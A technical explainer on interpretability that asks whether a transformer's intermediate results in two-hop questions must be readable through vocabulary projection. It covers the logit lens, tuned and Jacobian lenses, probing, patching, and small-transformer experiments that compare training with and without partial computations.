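# Must a Model's Correct Intermediate Results Be Readable as Tokens? Vocabulary Projection and the Effect of Training Data

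## Hidden states, intermediate results, and reading them as tokens

A language model computes its answer in a long series of numerical steps, and only the last one produces text. If a question takes two lookups, the result of the first may never appear in the output. Researchers can look for that result inside the model with vocabulary projection, better known as the logit lens, which converts the numbers the model holds partway through the computation into a ranking of words and parts of words. They often treat the right word at the top of the ranking as the sign that the first lookup took place. When the right word is not at the top, the interpretation is less clear, because a model could in principle do the first lookup correctly and hold the result in a form that this technique does not detect.

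*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) breaks the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" into two facts: the performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop task, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. John Lennon is the intermediate result, which work on two-hop questions usually calls the bridge entity. A model can answer correctly without this intermediate result, since the song and Yoko Ono may often occur together in its training text. Biran and colleagues therefore test the model on shortened versions of each question, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", and drop the question if the model still answers correctly.

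### From text to hidden states

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Rarer words take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each item in the vocabulary is the next token. Researchers therefore tend to phrase a question as an unfinished sentence, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and look at what the model predicts next.

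Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer turns the vector at every position into a new one of the same length. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. If each of the eight words in the unfinished sentence is a single token, a model with 32 layers produces 8 × 32 = 256 hidden states, and any number of them could in principle represent John Lennon.

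The architecture rules out some of them. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms each position separately. Causal masking restricts attention so that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "performer" therefore cannot depend on which song the sentence names later. The model can resolve "the performer of Imagine" no earlier than the last token of the song's title. Biran and colleagues concentrate on that position and on the final one, "is", where the model has to produce its answer.

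Layers add to the hidden state and do not overwrite it. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the state h at layer ℓ becomes

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where F_ℓ is whatever the layer computes. The h_ℓ that passes through unchanged is the residual connection. Because of it, the last hidden state is a sum: the token's starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. A contribution from layer 10 is still in that sum at layer 32, unless something in between has cancelled it.

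The model turns the last hidden state into a prediction by normalising the vector to a standard scale and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state, so a token scores highly when the state points in the direction of its row. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

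For example, suppose vectors have two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (2, 0) for "John", (1, 1) for "Yoko" and (0, 2) for "is". A normalised state of (1.5, 0.5) gives scores of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the state's most probable token is "John".

### Vocabulary projection

The model performs this last step only on the states that leave its final layer. Vocabulary projection performs it on a hidden state h from any earlier layer:

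p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

Norm is the model's final normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) specifies it as LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two common varieties, depending on the model. Some papers omit Norm from the formula. Leaving it out can change which token ranks first, because normalisation usually includes a learned weight for each coordinate.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020, as Belrose and colleagues recount, to decode the hidden states of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their own account of the formula makes its meaning plain. The model's true output depends on h plus everything that the remaining layers add to it. Vocabulary projection sets those later additions to zero. What comes out is the prediction the model would make if all the layers after this one contributed nothing. (A later variant, the tuned lens, puts a learned affine map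 for each layer in front of the projection.)

It seemed natural to expect a state encoding John Lennon to decode to "John". The unembedding matrix can be applied to the hidden state at any layer because, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out, all of a model's hidden states have the same shape. With residual connections, every layer adds to one running sum and the unembedding matrix reads the end of that sum, so one might expect the layers to share a single way of encoding things. Some models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the input vector for "John" is also the row that scores "John" at the output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which looks for the bridge entity in two-hop questions, projects hidden states through the transposed embedding matrix in this way.

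Two-hop questions give a separate reason to expect intermediate results to be readable as tokens. A model that can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" can already find the spouse when the name is in the text. Biran and colleagues hypothesize that a two-hop question triggers this kind of knowledge extraction twice. If so, the first lookup should produce something similar to what the model would get from reading the name in the text, and a method that compares hidden states with tokens should find it. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied vocabulary projection to two-hop questions to look for this intermediate result, which they call the implicit reasoning result.

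This makes readable states plausible but not necessary. Ordinary training applies the unembedding matrix only to the last hidden state, which *The Latin Substrate* gives as a reason to expect poorly calibrated readouts from earlier layers.

### Containing a result, using it, and reading as its token

Papers on the subject often conflate three properties of a hidden state. First, the state at "Imagine" may contain the intermediate result, meaning that someone could work out "John Lennon" from its numbers. Second, later layers may use the result, so that the answer would change if the state held a different performer. Third, the state may read as the right token, meaning that "John" gets the highest score under vocabulary projection. This is called vocabulary alignment.

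Researchers can find out what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some value from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the unchanged language model on many inputs, records the hidden states, labels each with the property of interest (here, the song's performer) and trains the classifier on the pairs. If the classifier is accurate on new examples, the property can be recovered from the states. However, if the same songs appear in training and testing, a large enough probe could memorise each song's performer and predict it from the first layer, before the model has retrieved it. Simple probes, often linear ones, reduce this risk, as does comparison with a control task in which the labels are random and only memorisation can help.

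Even a careful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov attributes this to the set-up, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its accuracy is measured without regard to how the model produces its output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention that a probe can detect information left over from earlier processing even though no later layer uses it.

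Testing for use requires an intervention. Patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, describe it as three runs, which look like this for the song question:

- In the clean run, the model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The right answer is Yoko Ono.
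- In the corrupted run, the sentence names "Born in the U.S.A." instead. Its performer is Bruce Springsteen, so the right answer is Patti Scialfa. The researcher stores the hidden states.
- In the patched run, the model gets the Imagine sentence again, but at one layer and one position a stored state from the corrupted run takes the place of the original. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

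The measure of success is how far the patch moves the output towards the corrupted run's answer:

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_clean) / (p_corrupted − p_clean)

Each p is the probability of "Patti" in the run named. If p is 0.01 in the clean run, 0.81 in the corrupted run and 0.61 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, so replacing this one vector raised the probability three quarters as much as replacing the song did. A value near 0 means the patch made almost no difference.

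A high value is ambiguous because the patch copies the entire state. At the lowest layers, this is much like changing the song title in the prompt, so the later layers may be using information about the song, before the model has identified the singer. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower patch that swaps only the component of the state that a probe has associated with the property. A low value is also ambiguous, since the model may hold a second copy of the information at another position.

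Vocabulary projection tests only for vocabulary alignment. Mathematically, it resembles a linear probe that uses the model's own output weights instead of weights fitted to the intermediate result. So a state that reads correctly over many different questions contains the result. A state also contains the result if later layers take the result from it. But the definitions don't imply that a state that is used will read correctly, or the reverse. "John" might rank first in a state that no later layer uses, and later layers might depend on a state in which "John" ranks four-thousandth. Lincroft and colleagues warn about both possibilities.

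*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains a probe to detect the bridge entity at two token positions and counts a detection at either one as evidence that the model uses the entity internally. By the definitions above, a detection is evidence only that the state contains the entity. *The Latin Substrate* interprets its own readouts more strictly, as a signal of decodability rather than direct causal evidence.

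### Scoring a readout

Vocabulary alignment over a set of questions is a matter of degree, and researchers usually summarize it with the mean reciprocal rank. They find the correct token's rank in the projection for each question, divide one by that rank, and average the results. If the correct token comes 1st, 2nd and 50th on three questions, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.51. The best score is 1, which requires the correct token to come first every time. Random ranks in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give an average score of roughly 0.0002.

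The score depends almost entirely on how often the right token ranks near the top. If the third token had ranked 5,000th, the score would still have been 0.50. A low score therefore means that the right token is seldom near the top, but gives little idea of how far down it ranks. On the standard definition, a high score means alignment, but Chang and colleagues associate alignment with a low score in one sentence and with a very high one in another.

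Some names, such as "John Lennon", span more than one token, so researchers must choose how to score them. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* ranks the first token of the name. Li and colleagues average the probabilities of all its tokens, arguing that the first token alone loses information and cannot distinguish "United Kingdom" from "United States". The choice of layer also matters, because accepting the best rank from any of 32 layers gives 32 opportunities for a chance match.

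Experiments with artificial tasks avoid the problem of names by making every entity a single token. Chang and colleagues write their two-hop task as t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). In the song question, x₁ is Imagine, x₂ is "performer", x₃ is "spouse" and t is Yoko Ono. The intermediate result, b = f₁(x₁, x₂), is John Lennon. A model trained only on complete examples has to produce t but never b. A partial computation is a training example that covers only one step, such as "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", where b is the output.

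With this notation, we can state two questions precisely. If a model gets t right, and its later layers use a hidden state that carries b, must that state also give b's token the highest score? Does the answer change when the training data include examples in which the model has to output b?

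## What correct answers require of a hidden state, and what they leave free

Suppose the training loss depends only on the model's final answer, t = f₂(b, x₃). The hidden states at earlier positions then affect the loss only through t. At x₂, the earliest position where the model could compute the intermediate result b, the state has to support the right answer for every x₃ that might follow. Two inputs with different intermediate results therefore need different states if some x₃ would give them different answers. If John Lennon and Bruce Springsteen had the same spouse, the same birthplace and the same value for every other relation in the task, the model could represent them identically and still answer every question correctly.

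For the opposite situation, Chang and colleagues call two pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₁′, x₂′) functionally equivalent if exchanging them never changes the answer, whatever x₃ is. In a two-hop task, all pairs with the same b are equivalent, so the model can give them the same state, but it doesn't have to, because the second lookup could map several states to one answer. The loss only limits which inputs may share a state. It doesn't involve b's token, so the model can use any code that the later layers can decode.

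### Three codes for one result

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose there are two possible intermediate results, P and Q, and a hidden state has four coordinates. The unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0, 0, 0) for P's token and (0, 1, 0, 0) for Q's, so their logits depend only on coordinates 1 and 2. We leave out normalisation and compare only these two tokens.

If the first lookup writes P as (1, 0, 0, 0), the scores are 1 for P and 0 for Q, and softmax gives P a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. If it writes P as (0, 0, 1, 0), both scores are 0 and each token gets a probability of 0.5. If it writes P as (0, 1, 0, 0), Q's token gets 0.73 and vocabulary projection ranks the wrong result first.

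The second lookup takes place at the final position, where attention brings in information from x₂ by multiplying the state there by a value matrix, W_V. Suppose the later layers need the pair (1, 0) for P and (0, 1) for Q. Each code then has a value matrix that delivers it:

| Code | State for P | State for Q | Rows of W_V | P's state reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | P, 0.73 |
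| Unreadable | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | nothing, 0.5 each |
| Misleading | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | Q, 0.73 |

The final position receives the same two numbers under all three codes, so the code does not affect the probability of any final answer. This assumes that the amount of attention paid to x₂ does not depend on the code. If it does, the matrices that set the attention need the same adjustment. Only vocabulary projection gives different results for the three codes. Under each code, a linear probe would separate P from Q perfectly, and patching Q's state into a run with P would change the answer completely.

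There are infinitely many such codes. Let A be any invertible matrix. If the first lookup writes Ah instead of h, and the value matrix changes from W_V to W_V A⁻¹, the final position receives W_V A⁻¹Ah = W_V h, as before. A correct answer therefore does not imply vocabulary alignment, even when the model uses the intermediate result. The example does not show which code gradient descent tends to find, although Chang and colleagues trained transformers whose states resemble the unreadable one.

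### Rotating the whole network

The coordinates of a hidden state are arbitrary to begin with, and one might think that this explains the example. It doesn't, because changing the coordinates of the whole network has no effect on a readout. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate every hidden state of a transformer without changing its output. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Every matrix that writes to the hidden states, including the embedding, has its output multiplied by R, and every matrix that reads from them first applies the inverse, Rᵀ. The unembedding matrix becomes W_U Rᵀ, and the scores are

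(W_U Rᵀ)(Rh) = W_U h

at every layer. In the example, exchanging coordinates 1 and 3 throughout the network turns the readable code for P into (0, 0, 1, 0). But P's row in the unembedding matrix also becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), so the score is still 1. What matters for readability is the relation between the state and the unembedding matrix, and this has to change for a readout to change.

The proof relies on RMSNorm dividing a vector by its length, which rotation preserves. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. They use the theorem to compress models by rotating the states so that the least important directions become separate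 coordinates, then deleting those coordinates. Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks after losing a quarter of its parameters.

Each layer adds to what it receives through the residual connection, so a model cannot freely choose a new coordinate system at every layer. Any rotation must stay the same from the embedding to the output. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) considers a simpler case in which each layer's states are stretched by a different factor. The function stays the same only if the residual connection also multiplies what passes through it, and an ordinary transformer has no such multiplier. The three codes avoid this restriction because they change only what one layer adds and how later components read that addition.

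### Where training forces alignment

At the last layer, vocabulary projection is the model's prediction. If training requires "John" after "The performer of Imagine is", then the last hidden state at "is" must give "John" the highest score. Many different vectors meet this requirement, but all of them are vocabulary-aligned.

This seems to extend to two-hop questions if the training data also include partial computations. Suppose the input (x₁, x₂) appears with b as the target. Because of causal masking, the states at x₂ are the same whether or not x₃ follows, so the last hidden state at x₂ must also read as b in the complete question.

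However, no later step can use the last hidden state at x₂, because attention in each layer reads the states produced by the layer before, and there is no layer after the last one. Only the unembedding matrix reads it. The second lookup has to take b from an earlier layer, where the model could still hold it as (0, 0, 1, 0) and convert it to (1, 0, 0, 0) afterwards for output. Partial computations therefore force alignment only in the last hidden state at x₂, which the second lookup does not read. An auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective, can constrain the earlier layers directly.

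Ordinary language-model training scores the model's prediction of the next token at every position. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the token after "Imagine" is "is". The loss at "Imagine" therefore requires the last hidden state there to read as "is", but gives no direct reason for any hidden state there to read as "John", the performer's first name.

### What a model's outputs determine

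Mathematicians call a representation identifiable if a model's outputs determine it, up to some specified set of changes. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study this for next-token prediction. They write the model as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden state for the text x, and g(y) is the unembedding row for token y. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to every next token after every text. How different can f and g be?

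*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves an earlier theorem for models that satisfy a diversity condition. Roughly, the last hidden states and the differences between unembedding rows must each span the whole space. The two models' last hidden states are then related by an invertible matrix M, so f = Mf̃, and the differences between their unembedding rows are related by the inverse transpose, M⁻ᵀ. M and M⁻ᵀ cancel in the dot product.

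Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have hidden states of different lengths. The linear relation then holds only for the parts of f and g that contribute to the dot product. The rest of the last hidden state can differ arbitrarily between the models, even non-linearly. In the worked example, coordinates 3 and 4 of the last hidden state could take any values without affecting the probabilities.

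The theorem fixes the readout at the last layer, since equal outputs imply equal differences between token scores. It does not extend to earlier layers, because f stands for the entire computation from the text to the last hidden state, which could be carried out in many ways. Requiring the right prediction after every prefix would not remove this freedom, because a layer can write b in some code at x₂, a later layer can pass it to the final position, and another can erase it at x₂ before the unembedding matrix is applied.

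The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, even at the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with almost the same output distribution but very dissimilar representations. Two separately trained models will agree only approximately, so the theorem does not guarantee that their last hidden states are similar.

### Why training might still favour a readable code

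Nothing forces hidden states in the middle layers to align with the vocabulary, but several features of real language models make alignment more likely than it would be if the code were chosen at random. The best case for this comes from work on large models by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a common format is useful because one component can write an intermediate result once and many others can read it. A language model receives and produces tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary would need little translation at either end.

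*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, suggests how training could arrive at such a format. Many components have to use the same direction for "basketball", but almost any direction would work. The update from a single training example may strengthen an arbitrary one. But in some contexts the model has to output "basketball", and those examples favour the direction of that token's unembedding row. Over many updates, the arbitrary directions would cancel out and the output direction would accumulate.

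This argument depends on a result having many uses. The review acknowledges that a concept written by one component and read by only one other may not use the shared direction. It also describes it as plausible that intermediate concepts are represented completely differently from output tokens, and as surprising that applying the unembedding matrix to them works at all. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect alignment in an artificial two-hop task, because b has only one use there and may never be an output.

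Tied embeddings, where the input and output share one matrix, add another pressure toward readable intermediate results. A second lookup that learned to read "John" from text may work best when the first lookup produces a similar representation. However, tying constrains only the two ends of the network, and earlier layers may have changed the name's representation considerably by the time a middle layer reads it. Tying can also make a readout misleading. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, vocabulary projection often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers.

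The next-token loss both encourages and discourages readable intermediate results. "John" is the correct next token in many places, so layers learn to write in the direction of its row in the unembedding matrix, and the first lookup may reuse the same weights. At "Imagine", though, a strong contribution towards "John" competes with the correct next token, "is", and later layers have to outweigh or cancel it. The unreadable code avoids this competition. Its perfect separation is an idealisation, because a real unembedding matrix has many more rows than columns, so every direction probably affects the logits to some extent. Some directions can still affect them much less than others.

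Gradient descent may also favour low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions. In the example, the states and unembedding rows together need only two coordinates in the readable code but four in the unreadable code, so this preference would favour the readable code over the unreadable one. But the misleading code also uses only coordinates 1 and 2, so the preference cannot explain why P should read as P and not as Q.

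### The tuned lens

There is good evidence that the middle layers of real models do not use exactly the same format as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that vocabulary projection gives each token, over a large body of text, with the average probability the model itself gives it. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

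They give two explanations. First, the later layers' contributions, which vocabulary projection leaves out, may have a large average that the model relies on as a constant. Second, the directions in which hidden states vary change gradually from layer to layer, and often change sharply at the last one. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector c_ℓ for each layer:

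p = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ))

The researcher keeps the language model frozen and fits A_ℓ and c_ℓ to make p as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The resulting predictions are much less biased and closer to that final prediction.

This helps predict the output, but it doesn't necessarily help find an intermediate result. The target at each position is the model's prediction there. In the song question, the target is "is" at "Imagine" and "Yoko" at the end. John Lennon is not the target at either position, and a map that turns his representation directly into "Yoko" would do well at the final one.

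Gurnee and colleagues observed this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with the intermediate result Mars and the answer red, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. Vocabulary projection showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate results, the tuned lens recovered fewer of these results than vocabulary projection did. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from the constant c_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

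### Readability depends on the decoder

Whether a state is readable through an affine map depends on how the map was chosen. A map that moves coordinates 3 and 4 into positions 1 and 2 makes the unreadable code read correctly, and one that swaps coordinates 1 and 2 does the same for the misleading code. If the researcher can choose any map after seeing which states represent P and Q, a correct readout shows only that a linear map can distinguish them.

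Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, leaves no such choice. They measure how a small change in a hidden state would change the last hidden states at the same and later positions, and average this over about a thousand texts. The resulting matrix J_ℓ replaces A_ℓ, with no constant. Ordinary vocabulary projection is the case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. A token ranks highly when the state tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. The method needs no labels for intermediate results, but it needs a model that sometimes outputs them. If training never requires b as an output, there is little reason to expect changes in the state to raise b's score.

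Averaging also affects what the Jacobian lens can detect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later positions and similar across contexts. An intermediate result's effects may vary too much across contexts to be detected. In a task with random answers, b's effect on the output depends entirely on x₃, and those effects could largely cancel in the average. The paper also proves that a direction the lens selects can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variation in hidden states. A readable token may therefore correspond to only a minor component of the state.

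In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) varied how flexible the decoder was by writing A_ℓ as the identity matrix plus a correction of limited rank. A higher rank lets the map change more directions. For states of length 4,096, a map with a rank-64 correction has about 0.5 million learned parameters, compared with about 16.8 million for an unrestricted map. On GPT-2 Small, the average KL divergence from the model's final prediction fell from 0.80 at rank 8 to 0.60 at rank 64, and was 0.54 for an unrestricted map. The hidden states were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the decoder.

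Different maps can work about equally well as translations. When Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a rank-64 correction directly, its divergence at the last layer was within 7% of the unrestricted map's. Cutting the unrestricted map's correction down to rank 64 instead raised the divergence by 54%, so direct training had found a different map.

A probe has still more freedom, because the researcher trains its output weights on labels for the intermediate result. It can then compute a result that the model has not computed. Suppose a state contains two digits, m and n, as separate linear features, and the intermediate result is their sum. A linear probe can give each possible sum s the score

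2s(m + n) − s²

which is highest when s = m + n. For 3 and 4, the scores are 48 for six, 49 for seven and 48 for eight. The probe answers "seven" from a state that contains only the 3 and the 4.

The usual precautions against memorisation would not reveal that the probe itself has learned addition, because it also succeeds on pairs of digits that it never saw in training. A linear probe would do poorly on a control task with a random label for each pair, which would make its success on the sums look more convincing. Vocabulary projection cannot learn the task because it has no parameters to fit.

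## Small transformers trained with and without examples of the first step

The theory permits both readable and unreadable codes, so only experiments can show which kind a model learns. In an artificial task, the experimenter can decide whether the intermediate result ever appears as an output. Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on two-hop examples with only the final answer as output, and compared them with one also trained on partial computations. In the models trained without partial computations, the token for the intermediate result b ranked, on average, hundreds or thousands of places from the top in every layer. In the model trained with them, it ranked first at x₂ from the third layer onwards.

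### A task made of random tables

The task is to compute t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where each input is one of 50 tokens. Chang and colleagues defined f₁ and f₂ as tables of 2,500 random entries each, so there are no regularities to exploit. For example, knowing f₁(3, 7) doesn't help predict f₁(7, 3).

They marked 70% of each table, or 1,750 entries, as available for training. About 61,000 triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) use only these entries, and the training set is 10,000 of these triples, chosen at random. The in-domain test set contains triples that do not occur in training, but both table entries behind each answer do. A control set contains triples that need at least one entry outside the training data. The model has GPT-2's architecture with 8 layers, hidden states of length 768 and random initial weights.

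A training example consists of three input tokens and the answer t. The value of b is always one of the 50 tokens used as inputs and answers, but no example shows which b goes with a pair (x₁, x₂). The model could memorise all 10,000 triples without ever computing b, but it would then fail on new triples.

### What the answers reveal about b

Suppose f₁(3, 7) and f₁(12, 5) are both 20. The training data might contain the triples (3, 7, 9) and (12, 5, 9), both with the answer 31, and (3, 7, 40) and (12, 5, 40), both with the answer 2. A learner could learn from these examples that the pairs (3, 7) and (12, 5) are interchangeable. If it has also seen (3, 7, 16) with the answer 44, it can predict 44 for (12, 5, 16) without having learned that the intermediate result is named "20".

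Chang and colleagues call two pairs functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k values of x₃ in the training data and have the same answer at every shared value. The k-coverage of a training set is everything that a learner can reach from a training example by repeatedly substituting one equivalent pair for another. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, concludes that if a learner generalises only by substitution, the data do not constrain its answers outside the coverage.

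The number k matters because two pairs with different intermediate results can agree by chance. The probability that they give the same answer is 1 in 50 at any one x₃, but only 1 in 125,000 at three. Strong evidence is scarce in a training set of 10,000, because each pair occurs with only five or six of the roughly 35 values of x₃ available to it. Each pair has about 35 partners with the same b, and simple probability suggests that it shares three or more values of x₃ with only about two of them.

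Chang and colleagues sorted the test triples by this measure of evidence, the largest k at which each was still covered. The model learned triples with a high k much sooner than those with a low k, which lagged even after long training. Accuracy on triples outside the coverage stayed at chance, 1 in 50, throughout. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found a similar divide on other tasks. Models that answered without writing out the steps scored 70–100% in some settings and close to zero in others, even when the task combined only two functions. The paper attributes the difference to whether the training and test data share equivalent compositions.

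We can estimate how much data this kind of learning takes. With n tokens, each b has about n pairs, and a training set of N triples contains any particular triple with probability p ≈ N/n³. Two pairs with the same b then share about np² values of x₃. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k/k!. For substitutions to connect all n pairs, each possible link needs a probability of about (ln n)/n, by a standard result on random graphs. Setting these two probabilities equal and dropping constants and logarithms gives

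N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

Chang and colleagues prove a precise version of this result. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and in their experiments they measured 2.26 for the 8-layer model and 2.28 for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, about 16 times as many. The required amount of data therefore depends on overlap among the complete examples and hardly at all on model size. None of this evidence involves the token for b.

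### Clustering at x₂

If two pairs produce similar states at x₂, the later layers will tend to give them the same answer for every x₃, including values that one of the pairs never had in training. A model that generalises by substitution should therefore produce similar states for pairs with the same b. Training may not reach this solution, since memorisation also fits the data. But the two tables need 3,500 entries in total, while memorisation needs 10,000 triples, and Chang and colleagues mention theoretical work suggesting that deep learning favours simpler solutions. Training also included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

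To measure clustering, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The intra–inter cosine gap is

gap = (average similarity of states with the same b) − (average similarity of states with different b)

If pairs of states with the same b have an average similarity of 0.8 and other pairs average 0.3, the gap is 0.5. A gap of zero means that states with the same b are, on average, no more alike than states with different b.

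After 50,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the largest gap anywhere in the network was 0.28 for test triples with k below 3, 0.43 for k = 3 and 0.50 for higher k. It was 0.00 for triples outside the coverage. A two-dimensional plot of the states at x₂ after layer 3 shows separate groups for different intermediate results. Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 70, 100, 150 and 200 tokens and found gaps of 0.46 to 0.53 and strong clustering at x₂ in the lower layers.

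The gap depends only on the states' positions relative to one another. Rotating every state at x₂ by the same matrix would leave the gap unchanged but change the tokens that vocabulary projection produces from each state. A gap of 0.50 is therefore compatible with any of the readable, unreadable and misleading codes described earlier.

### Where the second lookup gets its input

Clustering is evidence that the states at x₂ contain b. To test whether later layers use them, Chang and colleagues patched one state at a time, taking the replacement from a run in which x₁ and x₂ give a different b. The indirect effect is 1 if replacing that single state changes the answer's probability as much as replacing both tokens did. For test triples with k above 3, the effects were:

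| State after layer | Patch at x₂ | Patch at x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.96 |
| 5 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The answer depended on the state at x₂ after layers 1 and 2. During layer 3, attention copied the information for the second lookup to x₃, and after that the state at x₂ had almost no influence. The timing varied a little with the task. With 150 tokens, the states at x₂ and x₃ both influenced the answer after layer 3, with effects of 0.39 and 0.40. In a three-hop task, the first intermediate result moved from x₂ to x₃ during layer 2, then to x₄ during layers 4 and 5.

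The early effects could partly reflect the inputs rather than b. A stricter test would take the replacement from another pair with the same b. If the later layers use only b, this patch should leave the answer unchanged.

The value of −0.23 is odd because, in a model that answers correctly, the corrupted run's answer already has a probability close to zero in the clean run, so a patch can hardly lower it. A few unusual examples may dominate the average. The figures may instead come from a different measure, since the paper defines the effect with probabilities but the sample command in Chang and colleagues' code repository runs the patching script on ranks. In either case, the shift from x₂ to x₃ is too large to be in doubt.

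The two-dimensional plot shows clearly clustered states at x₂ after layer 3, but patching there changes almost nothing. So b can remain at x₂ in an orderly form after the second lookup has received it, which limits how much a readable state at x₂ reveals about the computation.

### Adding the first step to the training data

For the comparison of readability, Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and 10,000 complete examples again and trained for 40,000 epochs. One model saw only the complete examples. The other also saw all 2,500 partial computations, one for each pair of inputs. They then projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary and recorded the rank of b's token. These are the averages, rounded to whole numbers:

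| State after layer | Complete examples only, x₁ | Complete examples only, x₂ | With partial computations, x₂ | With partial computations, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,830 | 24,188 | 4,269 | 2,636 |
| 2 | 14,824 | 14,751 | 46 | 2,052 |
| 3 | 8,839 | 8,723 | 0 | 1,678 |
| 4 | 5,181 | 6,417 | 0 | 4,090 |
| 5 | 2,039 | 2,132 | 0 | 40,480 |
| 6 | 1,188 | 1,467 | 0 | 48,696 |
| 7 | 912 | 746 | 0 | 21,531 |
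| 8 | 3,302 | 2,710 | 0 | 12,325 |

Chang and colleagues label these numbers mean reciprocal rank, which cannot be right, because that score never exceeds 1. The numbers fit an average rank counted from zero, where 0 is first place. The largest, 48,696, is just below the size of the vocabulary, which consists of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and the few added for the task. On this reading, the paper correctly describes an aligned score as low in one place but mistakenly calls one "very high" in another. The version published at ICLR 2026 still has the label and both descriptions. The best evidence of what the scores measure is their values, because the code repository's instructions cover clustering and patching but mention no script for vocabulary projection.

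A few very bad ranks can dominate an average rank, unlike a mean reciprocal rank. If b came first for 99 inputs and 4,600th for one, the average would be 46, the same as at x₂ after layer 2 in the model with partial computations. So b may come first there for almost every input. The zeros are more informative, because an average that rounds to 0.0 means that b came first for at least 95% of the inputs.

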